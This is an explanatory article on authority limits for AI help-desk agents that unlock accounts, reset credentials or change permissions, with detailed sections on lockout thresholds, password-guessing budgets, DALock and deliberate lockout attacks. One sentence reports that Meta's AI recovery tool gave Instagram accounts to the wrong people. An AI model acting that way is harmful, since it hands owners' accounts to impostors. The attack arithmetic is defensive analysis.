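# Authority limits for AI agents that unlock accounts and change access permissions

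## Accounts, permissions and protective lockouts

A protective lockout disables a computer account, or one of its credentials, after failed logins or other signs of an attack. Even the right password does not work during the lockout. This blocks both a stranger guessing passwords and the account's owner, who then has to wait or ask for help, usually from an administrator or a help desk. Some companies now sell AI agents to do this part of the help desk's work. An AI agent here means a program built on a language model that can act through software tools as well as answer in text. An agent that can restore an owner's access can also give access to an impostor who tells a convincing story, and similar tools would let it issue new passwords or widen access rights. Authority limits define which actions such an agent can take, on which accounts and how often, and something outside the agent enforces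 them.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Before a shared computer system serves a request, it must establish who is asking (authentication) and determine what that person may do (authorization). Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), pictured a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard has to know who may enter, and visitors need a reliable way to prove who they are, because even a perfect list of names is useless if visitors can lie about theirs.

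A payroll clerk called Maria has an account, which is the record that represents her in her employer's computers. It is kept in an identity system, a central service that checks logins for email, payroll and other programs (Okta and Microsoft's Entra ID are two common ones). To log in, Maria gives her account name and presents credentials. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the login guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies a password as "something you know" and a phone that produces one-time codes as "something you have". A fingerprint is "something you are", and NIST accepts it only together with a physical device. Multi-factor authentication requires credentials of at least two of these kinds, so a thief who has learned Maria's password cannot log in with it alone.

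Once Maria has logged in, what she can do depends on her account's permissions. A permission is a recorded right of an account to read, change or run something. Maria's account can read employees' bank details and correct their hours, but it cannot release the monthly payment, which is her manager's job. Administrators usually define a role, such as "payroll clerk", attach a set of permissions to it and assign it to whoever does the work, rather than granting permissions one at a time. They may leave a permission out of a role deliberately. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of an airline whose reservation agents can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the list of reservations, so that a law enforcement request for passenger names goes to the right level of management first.

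Accounts also assign responsibility. In the glossary to their paper, Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal, the entity to which a system grants authorizations, as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". Whatever anyone does while logged in as Maria is logged as her action.

### Why an account stops working

One morning Maria cannot log in. Several quite different things may have happened.

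The identity system may have locked the account automatically after too many failed logins. Maria may have mistyped a new password, or a stranger may have been guessing passwords. A simple count of failures doesn't show which happened.

Someone may also suspect that a credential has been stolen. NIST requires the operator of a login system to force a password change when there is evidence of compromise. The operator must also be able to invalidate a device as soon as its owner reports that it may be lost or stolen.

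An administrator may have disabled the account on purpose. Under one control in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures, an organization disables the accounts of people who pose a significant risk within a period it sets, starting when it discovers the risk. According to the text reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, the control applies where reliable evidence indicates that someone intends to do harm or that an adversary will do harm through them. It could therefore apply to Maria even if she has done nothing wrong.

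Another possibility is that Maria no longer works there. CSF Tools' *AC-2(3): Disable Accounts* gives another control from the same catalogue, which covers accounts that have expired, no longer belong to anyone, violate the organization's policy or have been inactive for a set time. Open Security Architecture's summary says the catalogue's current revision also ties account management to terminations and transfers. Restoring a departed employee's account may not be simple. Okta's *Class UserLifecycleApi*, a reference for programmers, describes deactivation as a destructive operation that removes the user from every assigned application, may destroy email and files, and allows no recovery.

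Anyone Maria asks to undo the block needs to know which of these caused it, because the checks differ. After a run of failed logins, the helper mainly needs to confirm that the person asking is Maria. After a theft, the helper also needs to replace the old password, or the thief can get back in too. If an administrator suspended her or the company dismissed her, confirming her identity doesn't justify lifting the block, because the company has decided to keep her out. Only someone with authority over that decision should reverse it.

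Identity systems differ in how clearly they record why an account is blocked. Okta has separate states for accounts locked after failed logins, accounts suspended by an administrator, deactivated accounts and accounts with expired passwords. Its API's unlock operation applies to lockouts, while a suspended account needs a separate "unsuspend" operation. In Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs*, one field shows whether a user can authenticate, and its value is "false" for both locked accounts and disabled users. Ping provides other fields, but the one for the time of locking may be empty when failed passwords caused the lockout. A program that checked only the first field could mistake an account disabled because its owner was dismissed for one locked after mistyped passwords. Okta's "locked out" status shows that failed login attempts caused the lock, but not who made them.

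### Four actions and what each hands over

Help for someone in Maria's position can take four forms. The table sets out what happens if the person asking is an impostor.

| Action | What changes | What an impostor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking | The lockout ends and the credentials stay as they were | Entry with credentials already stolen, or more chances to guess |
| Resetting a credential | A new password or other credential replaces the old one | The account itself, unless a second factor stands in the way |
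| Removing or replacing a second factor | The old phone or other device stops counting, and a new one may take its place | The account, if the impostor already has the password |
| Changing permissions | What the account may read, change or run | Wider reach through an account already under the impostor's control |

Unlocking an account hands over the least. After Okta's unlock operation, the user can sign in with the current password, and nobody receives a new secret. But unlocking removes the lockout's protection, which matters a good deal if an attack is still going on.

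A credential reset creates a new means of access to an account, so it matters who receives it. Okta's reset produces a one-time token for setting a new password. According to BlinkOps' *Reset Password*, a guide to automating the operation, the system can email the resulting link to the user or return it to the program that requested the reset. In the second case, the program has the link needed to set a new password and controls where it is sent. Microsoft warns in its description of the *Helpdesk Administrator* role, whose holders reset passwords, that changing a user's password "may mean the ability to assume that user's identity and permissions."

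The second factor is easy to underrate because resetting it feels like helping someone with a broken phone. Okta's factor reset unenrolls every factor on the account while leaving the account active. If a thief has Maria's password but not her phone, the reset removes the only obstacle to getting in.

Changing the permissions on Maria's account affects what she, or anyone who later takes over the account, can access after logging in, but it doesn't help her log in. The consequences can reach far. Saltzer and Schroeder showed that to find out whether a user called O'Hara could access a certain file, one has to check whether he has access now, whether he may change the list of people with access, whether he may change who may change that list, and so on. The right to change permissions can therefore amount to having every permission it covers.

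An organization that sets authority limits must allow for ways around these boundaries. Resetting a credential can amount to changing permissions, depending on whose account it is. Microsoft's description of the *Privileged Authentication Administrator* role gives an example in which an administrator who can change credentials takes over the account of an application's owner, then uses it to assume the application's identity, which may have privileges the administrator never had. Microsoft divides the work of resetting passwords, managing login methods and assigning roles among its Helpdesk, Password, Authentication and Privileged Role administrators, and marks all four roles as privileged.

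Unlocking an account can also involve resetting its password. Microsoft lets an Entra administrator end a lockout early, but for the procedure it refers to the instructions for resetting a password. Similarly, if a user tells the self-service page that they know their password, the lockout timer keeps running, and they have to change the password to clear it. An agent "for unlocking accounts" may therefore, on some systems, need permission to replace credentials. Anyone approving its permissions should check what operation the tool performs, whatever the tool is called.

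### Design principles and the cost of refusal

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight principles for the design of protection mechanisms. Three bear directly on who should hold these powers.

Least privilege means that every program and user has only the privileges its job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege. Microsoft's Password Administrator role partly follows this principle. Its holder can reset passwords only for ordinary users, other Password Administrators and holders of two minor roles.

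Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it, which makes the designer's mistakes easier to catch. If the designer forgets to grant access, a user complains and the mistake soon comes to light, but if the designer forgets to prohibit it, people get in and the mistake may go unnoticed. For an agent, this favors listing the accounts it may act on rather than those it may not.

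Separation of privilege means that a lock needs two keys, held by different parties. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons, where no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. An approval step for an agent follows this principle only if the approver can refuse and has some independent grounds for deciding.

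Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat these principles as absolute rules. They wrote that a violation is "a symptom of potential trouble" that calls for careful review. One reason for this caution is that security also aims for availability, which refusing access works against. NIST's glossary entry *availability* defines it as "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information." Saltzer and Schroeder counted denial of use as one of three kinds of security violation, along with the unauthorized reading and the unauthorized changing of information. A stranger who types wrong passwords into Maria's account until it locks has denied her use of it without seeing her data. NIST notes in its control on failed logins, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-7*, that automatic lockouts are usually temporary because of their potential for denial of service.

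This somewhat weakens the case for fail-safe defaults. Saltzer and Schroeder called a mistaken refusal safe because people detect it quickly, but detection helps Maria only if somebody then fixes the mistake, and she cannot wait long on the day before payroll. A quick, easy way to undo mistaken lockouts therefore has security value, which is the case for giving the work to an agent.

### How an AI agent reaches an account

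A language model on its own produces text, so to act on an account it needs a tool, an operation that the operator has made available to it. The model writes a request for the tool with the inputs filled in, and the surrounding software passes it to the identity system along with a credential that the operator has supplied. Many such tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting language models to other software.

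CData's *UnlockUser* (2025) documents one such tool, for Okta. The tool takes one input, the user's ID, and returns a status. The request has no field for the reason for the lockout, evidence that the person asking owns the account, or the name of anyone who approved the unlock. Any such checks would have to happen elsewhere. The identity system can authenticate the software that makes the call and check whether it has permission to unlock accounts, but the only information it receives about Maria is her user ID.

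Harmony's *Account Unlock* describes a commercial agent that unlocks Okta and Entra accounts. When an employee writes that she cannot sign in, the agent confirms her identity, checks the account's status, determines the cause of the lockout, starts the unlock and tells her to try again, with no technician involved. It does not automatically unlock accounts that someone has disabled for administrative or compliance reasons. It passes cases it cannot resolve to a human and logs what it does.

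This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it includes no figures on wrongly granted unlocks. Harmony does not say how the agent confirms an identity, or whether unlocking an Entra account also changes the password. Its example causes of a lockout, too many failed sign-ins and Microsoft's smart lockout, are again just names for the rule that locked the account. An agent could report either one correctly and still not know whether an attacker had triggered it.

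Such gaps can be harmful, as Meta found in 2026 when its AI recovery tool gave away Instagram accounts. An organization that wants an agent at its help desk has to decide whether the agent may act alone, only after a person approves, or never. It has to make that decision separately for unlocking accounts, resetting credentials, changing second factors and changing permissions.

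## How the lockout threshold trades guessing risk against locked-out users

Systems usually lock an account when the number of wrong passwords reaches a threshold. A low threshold gives a stranger few guesses at Maria's password, but she will sometimes lock herself out and need help. Raising the threshold makes this less likely but allows the stranger more guesses. The threshold also affects what a helper can conclude from a lockout, because three failures may well be Maria's typing, while a hundred in a row need another explanation.

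### Counting strikes

Researchers call the usual lockout rule "K-strikes". *DALock* (Blocki and Zhang, 2022) describes a login server that counts wrong passwords for each account and resets the count to zero after a successful login. If the count reaches the threshold K within a set time, such as 24 hours, the server locks the account until the owner clears the lock, for example by resetting the password or solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs).

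Blocki and Zhang take from earlier studies of typing errors that about 7.5% of login attempts are mistakes. If each attempt fails independently at that rate, a three-failure threshold would lock out an honest user with probability 0.075³, or about once in 2,370 visits. Someone who logs in twice a day would then have roughly a 14% chance of being locked out at least once in 180 days. With a threshold (K) of 10, an honest lockout would be almost impossible by the same calculation.

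Maria's counter clears when she logs in, so an attacker can make K − 1 wrong guesses, wait for her to log in, and start again. His guess budget, the number of guesses he can make on one account in a given time, is therefore much larger than K. The table covers the case where the owner logs in once a day and the attacker times his guesses perfectly.

| Threshold K | Chance that an honest user fails K times in a row | Guesses between two logins by the owner | Guesses in 180 days |
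|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 2,370 | 2 | 360 |
| 5 | 1 in 420,000 | 4 | 720 |
| 10 | 1 in 180 billion | 9 | 1,620 |
| 100 | practically zero | 99 | 17,820 |

An attacker who gets only a few guesses per account can still break into some of them, because many people choose the same passwords. Blocki and Zhang studied eight large password collections, seven of them from data breaches. The most common password in each was used on 0.08% to 1.5% of accounts, and the ten most common together on 0.5% to 3.7%.

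Systems traditionally lock an account after three failed login attempts. In 2003, Sacha Brostoff and Angela Sasse argued for raising the limit to ten, after examining real login attempts at a large university. According to Herley and Schechter (2019), in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale*, Brostoff and Sasse found that the higher limit would let hardly any more attacks through and would prevent many unnecessary lockouts. Other researchers have proposed five as a compromise.

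The honest-user column in the table is too optimistic because real failures aren't independent. Someone who has forgotten her password fails every time. A phone that keeps trying an old saved password after Maria has changed it will eventually reach any threshold. Blocki and Zhang left both cases out of their simulations. If nobody is attacking, they are much more likely than typing errors to cause a ten-strike lockout, and unlocking the account fixes neither. The forgetful user needs a new password, and the phone will lock the account again until someone updates its saved password.

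### NIST's limit of 100

NIST's login guidelines, revised in July 2025, allow at most 100 consecutive failures with one credential on one account. The operator must then disable the credential until its owner registers it with the account again. Organizations may set a lower limit. NIST is stricter about fingerprints and other biometrics. After five failures the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 it must disable the biometric and offer another method if one is available. Both limits double for systems that can detect fake biometrics.

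NIST chose a limit of 100 guesses to balance the chance of a correct guess against the need for account recovery once an owner has hit the limit. In its example, a six-digit one-time code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. An attacker who used up the limit on 10,000 accounts could expect to guess right on about one, and would disable the codes on nearly all the others. NIST adds that when a server sends codes to a phone, issuing a new code must not reset the count, because an attacker could otherwise keep guessing by requesting new codes.

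This calculation doesn't apply to passwords, because people don't pick them at random. Herley and Schechter report that a list of about 100 passwords typically covers around 5% of the accounts in breached collections, which is 500 times the attacker's chance against the six-digit code. An attacker who knows the target's personal details and their password from another site can do far better. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Measurement Study of Authentication Rate-Limiting Mechanisms of Modern Websites*, cite experiments by Wang and others in which algorithms given this information were tested on leaked data. Within 100 guesses, they found the passwords of 73% of ordinary users and 32% of security-savvy ones. NIST had once claimed in its guidance that operators could "readily" deal with online guessing by throttling it, but Lu and colleagues note that it dropped that remark after Wang's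 paper appeared.

Besides the limit, NIST requires a password to have at least 15 characters if it is the only credential, and requires the server to reject common or compromised passwords when users choose them. The list of rejected passwords should be long enough to cover what an attacker is likely to guess before reaching the limit. An organization that adopts the limit of 100 without such a list leaves those 5% of accounts exposed. The list offers little protection against an attacker who tries variations on Maria's old password, but a second factor would still stop that attacker.

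### What popular websites enforced

Lu and colleagues tested how much real websites limited password guessing. They opened their own accounts at 182 of the 500 most visited sites in the United States and had a program repeatedly try to log in with wrong passwords. The program made its attempts at fixed intervals, which it lengthened in steps from 8 seconds to 1,024 seconds (about 17 minutes). The researchers also varied the network (IP) address the attempts came from and deleted cookies, the small files a site uses to recognize a browser.

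At one guess every 8 seconds, or 10,800 a day, 63 sites allowed more than 100 wrong guesses without locking the account or showing a CAPTCHA. At the slowest pace, 112 sites did, and another 19 allowed this many when the program changed its IP address. Together, these 131 of the 182 sites (72%) let an attacker keep guessing at least 84 passwords a day. At 84 a day, an attacker would pass NIST's limit on the second day.

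The time window matters as much as K. The 49 sites that stopped the program at 8-second intervals but not at some slower pace apparently let their counters expire between attempts, so an attacker could avoid the lockout by guessing more slowly. Lu and colleagues recommend not resetting the counter too often and counting failures by account, because an attacker can change his IP address and delete cookies.

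Of the 51 sites that limited repeated password guesses, 23 showed a CAPTCHA. The other 28 locked the account against everyone, including an owner with the right password, so anyone can lock an owner out on purpose. Lu and colleagues prefer requiring a CAPTCHA or a second factor once an account reaches the threshold. The CAPTCHA is weaker, since attackers can pay people or use software to solve it.

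These figures are old, and the sites may have changed their rules since. The sample may also have been biased toward lax sites. The researchers excluded 104 sites that required a phone number, a payment card or something similar to open an account, and those sites may have been more careful about logins too. They also couldn't test a few sites that rejected even the correct password after several failures. In an earlier and simpler test in 2010, Joseph Bonneau and Sören Preibusch found that 126 of 150 randomly chosen sites allowed more than 100 attempts. The samples and methods differ too much to measure a trend, but neither result suggests that strict lockouts were the norm on the public web.

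### Weighing each guess by its popularity

K-strikes treats all wrong passwords alike. Blocki and Zhang's proposal, DALock, is based on the observation that honest mistakes usually look different from attackers' guesses. If Maria misremembers the capital letters in a long password, she types something that hardly anyone else uses, while a stranger who knows nothing about her tries the most common passwords.

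DALock therefore keeps two numbers for each account. One is the ordinary strike count. The other is the hit count, which starts at zero and grows with every wrong password by the estimated share of users who have chosen that password. The server locks the account when either condition holds:

strike count ≥ K, or hit count ≥ Ψ

Ψ (psi) is a second threshold set by the operator. In Blocki and Zhang's example, 3% of users have the password "aaa", 1.7% have "bbb" and 0.8% have "ccc". Trying all three on someone else's account raises its hit count by 0.03 + 0.017 + 0.008 = 0.055. A successful login resets the strike count but not the hit count, so the attacker can no longer regain all his guesses by waiting for Maria to log in.

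The reason this works is that the popularity of a password is also the chance that it opens a randomly chosen account. Suppose the server's estimates are exact. The attacker can then make a set of guesses S whose popularity adds up to at most Ψ, plus one last guess that may trigger the lock. His total chance of success is

P(last guess) + the sum of P(pw) over all passwords pw in S ≤ P₁ + Ψ

where P(pw) is the share of accounts with the password pw and P₁ is the share with the most popular one. However long he keeps trying, he can't do better than this.

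The bound was tight in one of the simulations, which used passwords stolen from CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. The most popular password belonged to 1.29% of accounts. Blocki and Zhang set Ψ to 2⁻¹⁰, just under 0.1%, which gives a bound of about 1.39%. The simulated attacker broke into 1.4% of accounts, compared with 5.8% under three strikes. The ten most popular passwords together would have opened only 3.72% of accounts, so under three strikes the attacker must have made far more than three guesses per account, which the resets made possible.

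The server can only estimate how popular each password is, and keeping a readable list of everyone's passwords would be reckless. Blocki and Zhang mainly used a count sketch, a compact table that gives approximate counts without storing the passwords. They added random noise so that a thief who copied the table once would learn little about any one user's password. As an alternative, they tried password strength meters, which need no data from the organization's own users. Attackers can exploit bad estimates by guessing passwords that are more common than the server estimates, since these use up less of the hit count than they should.

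To test the design, Blocki and Zhang simulated a million users over 180 days. Each user drew a password from one of the real collections and logged in at a rate between twice a day and once a month. Users made mistakes in 7.5% of attempts, usually by mistyping and otherwise by entering a password from another site. Blocki and Zhang ran one set of simulations without an attacker to measure how many accounts locked because of honest mistakes. In a second set, they added an attacker who knew more than a real attacker of this kind would: the true popularity of every password, how DALock worked and each user's login times.

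The published paper's main result is that DALock cut the attacker's success rate to 0.05%, compared with 1% under three strikes, and unwanted lockouts to 0.08%, compared with 4%. An earlier version, *DALock* (2020), compared the 0.05% with 1% under ten strikes. The published claim is stronger because DALock now outperforms the stricter three-strikes rule on both measures. Applying the earlier arithmetic for three failures in a row to the simulation's mix of frequent and occasional users gives 4.3%, close to the reported 4%.

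The headline figures somewhat overstate DALock's benefit, because part of the gain can come from banning popular passwords. On bfield, the smallest collection, DALock locked out 2.56% of honest users when they could choose any password, but only 0.08% when the server banned the 1,000 most popular ones. With that ban, the attacker succeeded on 0.08% of accounts under DALock and 0.536% under three strikes. DALock was still much better without a ban on the CSDN collection, where it locked out 0.5% of honest users, compared with 4% under three strikes. Bans also inconvenience users, since banning 100,000 passwords would force between 10% and 50% of them to pick something else.

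A reliable count sketch also needs around 300,000 passwords, far more than most employers have. With a sketch trained on a small sample, DALock was sometimes slightly less secure than a three-strikes policy. A password strength meter would suit a small organization better, but it protected accounts less well than the sketch. On the CSDN data, the attacker broke into 4.6% of accounts when DALock used the meter and 1.4% when it used the sketch.

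Blocki and Zhang did not simulate a targeted attacker, and they acknowledge that only a long study with real users could show how usable DALock is. I worry more about a gap in the design against targeted attackers than about the gap in testing.

An attacker who knows Maria's old passwords will try variations that are rare among users in general, so his guesses add little to the hit count. With the strike limit K set to 10, he gets nine guesses between her logins, compared with two under a three-strike limit.

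The two counts would be useful evidence for whoever has to undo a lockout. A high hit count means someone tried popular passwords, which suggests an attack. Ten strikes with a hit count near zero look more like a confused owner or a phone still using an old password, although a targeted attacker would produce the same counts.

### Guesses spread over many accounts

All the rules so far count failures on one account at a time. An attacker who doesn't care whose account he gets can try one common password on each of ten million accounts. Herley and Schechter put the success rate of such guessing at about 0.1% per guess at best, which would still give him around 10,000 accounts. Each account records at most one failure, so no threshold above one will stop him, and a threshold of one would lock out everybody who makes a typing error. DALock could lock an account after a single wrong guess of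 a very popular password, but the attacker would still have access to the accounts where that guess was right.

Blocking IP addresses that send many failed logins helps only if the attacker has few addresses. Herley and Schechter note that many attackers control millions, often through botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The owners of those computers also use them for ordinary logins.

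Studies of real login records confirm that attacks get past such defenses. *Araña* (2023) analyzed more than 34 million login requests at two large universities, along with thousands of reports of compromised accounts, and identified 29 clusters of attacks. Many of these involved break-ins that the universities' security engineers hadn't known about. Another study examined four years of password guessing against more than 500 servers at CloudLab, a computing facility. Blocking based on the rate of attempts caught 66.1% of the attacks, while a method based on the attackers' observed behavior caught 99.5% and raised 83% fewer false alarms. These percentages may not hold for ordinary user accounts, because the attacks targeted remote access to servers.

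Herley and Schechter propose looking at the traffic of the whole service to estimate the odds that a given request is malicious. Let x be some feature of a request, such as a failed login with one of the 100 most common passwords. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a request with x is malicious = (share of malicious requests with x ÷ share of honest requests with x) × (malicious requests ÷ honest requests)

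The server can't measure any of these quantities directly, because nobody labels requests as honest or malicious. Even a human reviewer couldn't label them from a time, an address and a browser name. The method instead relies on the fact that guessing attacks nearly always fail.

Let F be the number of failed logins in some portion of the traffic and L the number of successful ones. Almost all the successes are honest. If honest users succeed 95% of the time, attackers succeed 0.1% of the time and each group sends half the requests, honest successes outnumber malicious ones by about 950 to 1. Therefore

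F/L ≈ c + (malicious failures ÷ honest successes)

where c is the number of failures per success among honest users. If they fail 7% of the time, c is 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. Across a large population c should be nearly constant, and attacks can push F/L above it but can't pull it below.

To find c, the operator divides the traffic into large groups by account, address range, browser or time and looks for the group with the lowest F/L. An attacker is unlikely to have a complete list of accounts or to use every address range, so some groups should be almost free of attacks. If the ratio in one group stays steady for weeks, and groups formed in other ways have the same ratio, the operator can be fairly confident in that value.

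Once c is known, the malicious failures in any other group are about F − cL, and the honest requests are L + cL. With 100,000 successes, 50,000 failures and c at 0.075, about 42,500 of the failures came from attackers. The ratio of malicious to honest requests is

(F − cL) ÷ (L(1 + c))

The group with the fewest attacks also shows how often x occurs in honest traffic. In the notation of Herley and Schechter's slides, if α is the honest share of a group's traffic, then

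Observed(x) = α × Clean(x) + (1 − α) × Abuse(x)

Solving this for Abuse(x) and substituting it into Bayes' rule leaves a short formula:

odds = Observed(x) ÷ (α × Clean(x)) − 1

In words, the operator compares how often x occurs with how often honest users alone would produce it.

Herley and Schechter illustrate the method with invented numbers. A quarter of a service's requests are malicious, and the attacker has a list of 80% of the accounts. Failed logins with one of the 100 most common passwords make up 97% of the attacker's requests and 0.5% of honest ones. For accounts on the list, the honest share of requests, α, is about 0.706, and such failures make up about 28.9% of all requests. The odds that such a failure is malicious are therefore 0.289 ÷ (0.706 × 0.005) − 1, or about 81 to 1. The odds for the same failure on an account that isn't on the list are zero, because all the traffic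 observed there is honest.

They calculated how errors in c, the rate at which honest users fail, would affect the estimates, but did not report results from live traffic. In their harsher case, c is 7% but the operator believes it is 8.26%. Their formula then estimates a true ratio of 0.4 malicious requests per honest one as about 0.38, and a ratio of 0.1 as 0.085. A light attack with a ratio of 0.02 nearly disappears, with an estimate of 0.006. Overestimating c makes traffic look less malicious than it is, so the method would be more likely to miss attacks than to accuse honest users.

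The method also depends on attackers failing, so Herley and Schechter exclude those who reuse passwords stolen from other sites, since many of their logins succeed. Honest users must fail at similar rates across the groups, so phones have to be treated separately because people mistype more on touchscreens. The service also needs millions of honest users to estimate the odds accurately. Maria's employer couldn't do this with its own logins, but a company that runs identity systems for many employers might.

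Such a company could keep a running average of the odds for each account, and Herley and Schechter suggest flagging accounts with a high average for audit or extra protection. These flags would help an agent that receives an unlock request, because an agent that sees only Maria's account can't detect an attacker who is working through every account at the company. Her failure count can look harmless during such an attack.

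## How lockouts shut out legitimate users

Anyone who knows a user's account name can deliberately lock that user out by typing wrong passwords. Account names are seldom secret, since many employers base them on real names and also use them as email addresses. *CompChall* (2011), a paper on defenses against password guessing, mentions reports from Yahoo that bidders in its auctions locked the accounts of rival bidders.

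### The arithmetic of keeping an account locked

Suppose a system locks an account for 15 minutes after 10 failed logins. To keep it locked, an attacker needs to send ten wrong passwords each time a lock expires, which is 40 an hour or 960 a day. If he instead sent one every 90 seconds, each new lock would take about 15 minutes to trigger, and the legitimate user could log in nearly half the time.

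In general, for a threshold of K failures and a lock of D minutes,

attempts needed per hour = K × 60 ÷ D

The table applies this to rules that organizations recommended or required in 2019, as Liu, Squires and colleagues, in *Account Lockouts*, reported them.

| Source of the rule | Failures allowed | Length of lock | Attempts per hour to keep an account locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS Institute, a security training body | 5 | 30 minutes | 10 |
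| Payment card industry | 6 | 30 minutes | 12 |
| Microsoft, for Windows Server | 10 | 15 minutes | 40 |
| Microsoft, for its cloud identity system | 10 | 1 minute | 600 |
| NIST, at its most lenient | 100 | 30 seconds | 12,000 |

The same formula gives the maximum number of passwords an attacker can try per hour while the owner is away. Any change to K or D that halves this number therefore also halves the effort needed to keep the owner locked out.

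A lock that never expires takes even less effort to abuse. NIST's current rule creates this kind of lock, so 100 wrong entries in a row keep the owner out until she completes account recovery, after which the attacker can start over.

Each lockout may also lead to a support call, which the employer pays for. *CompChall* estimated a cost of at least $5 per user per year, assuming each user locked an account once every five years, or $25 a call. The figure is old and depends on that assumption about how often people lock themselves out. Still, at that price, an attacker who locked 5,000 accounts once could cause $125,000 in support costs.

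### A test at a working company

Liu and colleagues tried the attack at a multinational company with more than 5,000 employees, which took part on condition of anonymity. The company set up a test account modeled on an ordinary employee's and gave the researchers the account's name but not its password. The company checked logins for most of its services with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on an organization's own servers.

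The researchers used only public information to look for places where they could enter passwords. They found a webmail page at "mail" followed by the company's domain name. They took the usual name for a Skype for Business server from Microsoft's documentation and found that the company had one at that address. Both checked logins against the company's own Active Directory servers.

A program then tried random passwords on the email page about 200 times a minute. Liu and colleagues chose that rate to trigger even the most lenient lockout rule in the table, 100 failures every 30 seconds. The traffic was only 13 kilobytes a second. The company's administrator confirmed that the account was locked out of its resources for as long as the attack ran. In a second test, the researchers locked the account by typing ten wrong passwords by hand into the Skype for Business page. A free tool they had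 used to find the page could have automated this step.

Each login attempt used about 4 kilobytes. If accounts lock for 15 minutes after 10 failed attempts, keeping all 5,000 employees locked out would take 200,000 attempts an hour, or roughly 220 kilobytes a second, which an ordinary home internet connection could carry.

All the attempts in the test came from one IP address, so blocking that address would have stopped them. An attacker with a botnet could use a different address for each attempt, and the company had no defense against that. The company followed standard industry practice, so *System Password Security* (2025) seems too reassuring when it attributes the risk of such attacks to improper configuration of the lockout.

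### How many organizations were exposed

Liu and colleagues studied how common the problem was among the Fortune 1000 companies and 1,066 universities. They looked up each organization's domain name, searched public internet records for its Microsoft email and Skype for Business servers, and checked those servers for login pages. They found at least one exposed login point at 765 companies (76.5%) and 616 universities (57.8%).

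The researchers inferred that an organization was vulnerable from the kind of login page it exposed, without trying to lock any accounts. Some organizations may have had defenses that weren't visible from outside. But the survey covered only Microsoft's products, so the remaining companies and universities weren't necessarily safe. The figures date from 2019, and organizations have had years to move or close those pages.

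More recent reports cover attempts to break in, which can lock accounts as a side effect. Cisco warned in 2024 that password spraying (trying a few passwords on many accounts) against remote-access services could lock accounts and cause conditions similar to a denial-of-service attack. SC Media's *Password spraying attacks surge 155x, exploiting legacy authentication flaws* reports that the security company Huntress saw spraying increase 155-fold in the first half of 2026, driven by one campaign whose operators changed IP addresses too quickly for blocking to work. *81 million login attempts hit Microsoft 365 accounts as hackers try password-spraying* (Collins, 2026) describes an attack that may have been part of the same campaign. These figures don't measure how many owners were locked out, but they suggest that an organization can suffer waves of lockouts that nobody intended to cause.

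### Why single sign-on spreads the damage

Maria uses one password for email, payroll and her other programs (single sign-on), so one lock can keep her out of all of them. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 42,232 websites relied on a single identity provider.

If Active Directory locks an account on one of the company's own servers, all its other Active Directory servers lock it too, and the lock may spread to Microsoft's cloud, depending on the settings. A lock that starts in the cloud doesn't spread back to the company's servers. An attacker who wants to cause the most trouble will therefore look for a login page connected to the company's own servers. In the survey, 360 of the companies had Skype for Business connected to their own servers, and 190 ran their own Microsoft email servers.

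A lockout can also confuse a helper because it may not affect every program at once. Microsoft's web server software stores accepted logins for 15 minutes by default, so Maria's webmail may keep working briefly after her account locks, even though she can't log in to her other programs.

### Why a second factor doesn't prevent it

Multi-factor authentication does little to stop a stranger from locking someone out of their account. In the Active Directory setup that Liu and colleagues describe, the server asks for the second factor only after it has accepted the password. A wrong password still adds to the failure count, and after enough failures the account locks, even if its owner then arrives with the right password and phone. Liu and colleagues blame the lockout policy, which counts failures without considering what other evidence a person could offer.

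The second factor may have its own lockout. The University of Idaho's *What are the Microsoft Entra MFA account lockout settings?* lists a limit of three denied requests, followed by a 15-minute block. A thief with Maria's password could presumably trigger the block by sending requests to her phone that she rightly denies.

On May 31, 2026, the password manager Dashlane automatically suspended customers' accounts after attackers tried to add new devices to them and entered wrong verification codes. Help Net Security's *Brute-force attack triggers Dashlane account lockouts* (2026) reports that the suspension emails told customers to contact support, and that some customers wondered whether the emails were genuine. Dashlane later lifted the suspensions. Thubron's *Dashlane users locked out after brute-force attacks target password manager accounts* reports that the attackers downloaded encrypted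 copies of fewer than 20 customers' stored passwords. Dashlane did not disclose how many accounts the attackers had targeted, so nobody outside the company can compare the number of owners locked out with the number of break-ins prevented.

Passkeys, cryptographic keys that users register in advance, could help locked-out users log in without a password. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra ID authentication overhaul to start in September 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft planned to make passkeys the default in Entra from September 1, 2026. A passkey will get a user past a lockout if the system has disabled only the password, but not if it has locked the whole account.

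### Separate counters for people the system knows

Keeping the lock in place for strangers and giving the owner another way in is better than simply lifting the lock. The usual method is to count failed logins separately when they show some sign of being hers. For example, a website can store a cookie in her browser when she logs in successfully and keep a separate count of later failures from that browser. A stranger without the cookie can then lock out only unknown browsers.

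Cookies of this sort don't work for older email programs or video-conferencing equipment, which have no browser. Liu and colleagues therefore designed what they call authentication pools, which work without changes to the login servers or the programs people use. A proxy, a computer that sits in front of the login servers, sorts each attempt into one of four pools:

- attempts from inside the organization's network;
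- attempts carrying a token that a modified router in the employee's home adds automatically;
- attempts in which the user has typed a secret code after the account name;
- everything else.

Every pool has its own failure count and threshold. In the example setup, the threshold is 100 for the pool inside the network and 5 for each of the other pools.

Suppose someone has locked Maria's account and she logs in from home as "maria+4821". The proxy checks the code after the plus sign. If the code is right and her pool has attempts left, the proxy unlocks the account in Active Directory, submits her name and password to be checked, and then locks the account again. It restores the old failure count by sending that many wrong passwords. Maria still needs the right password, because the code only gets her past the lock.

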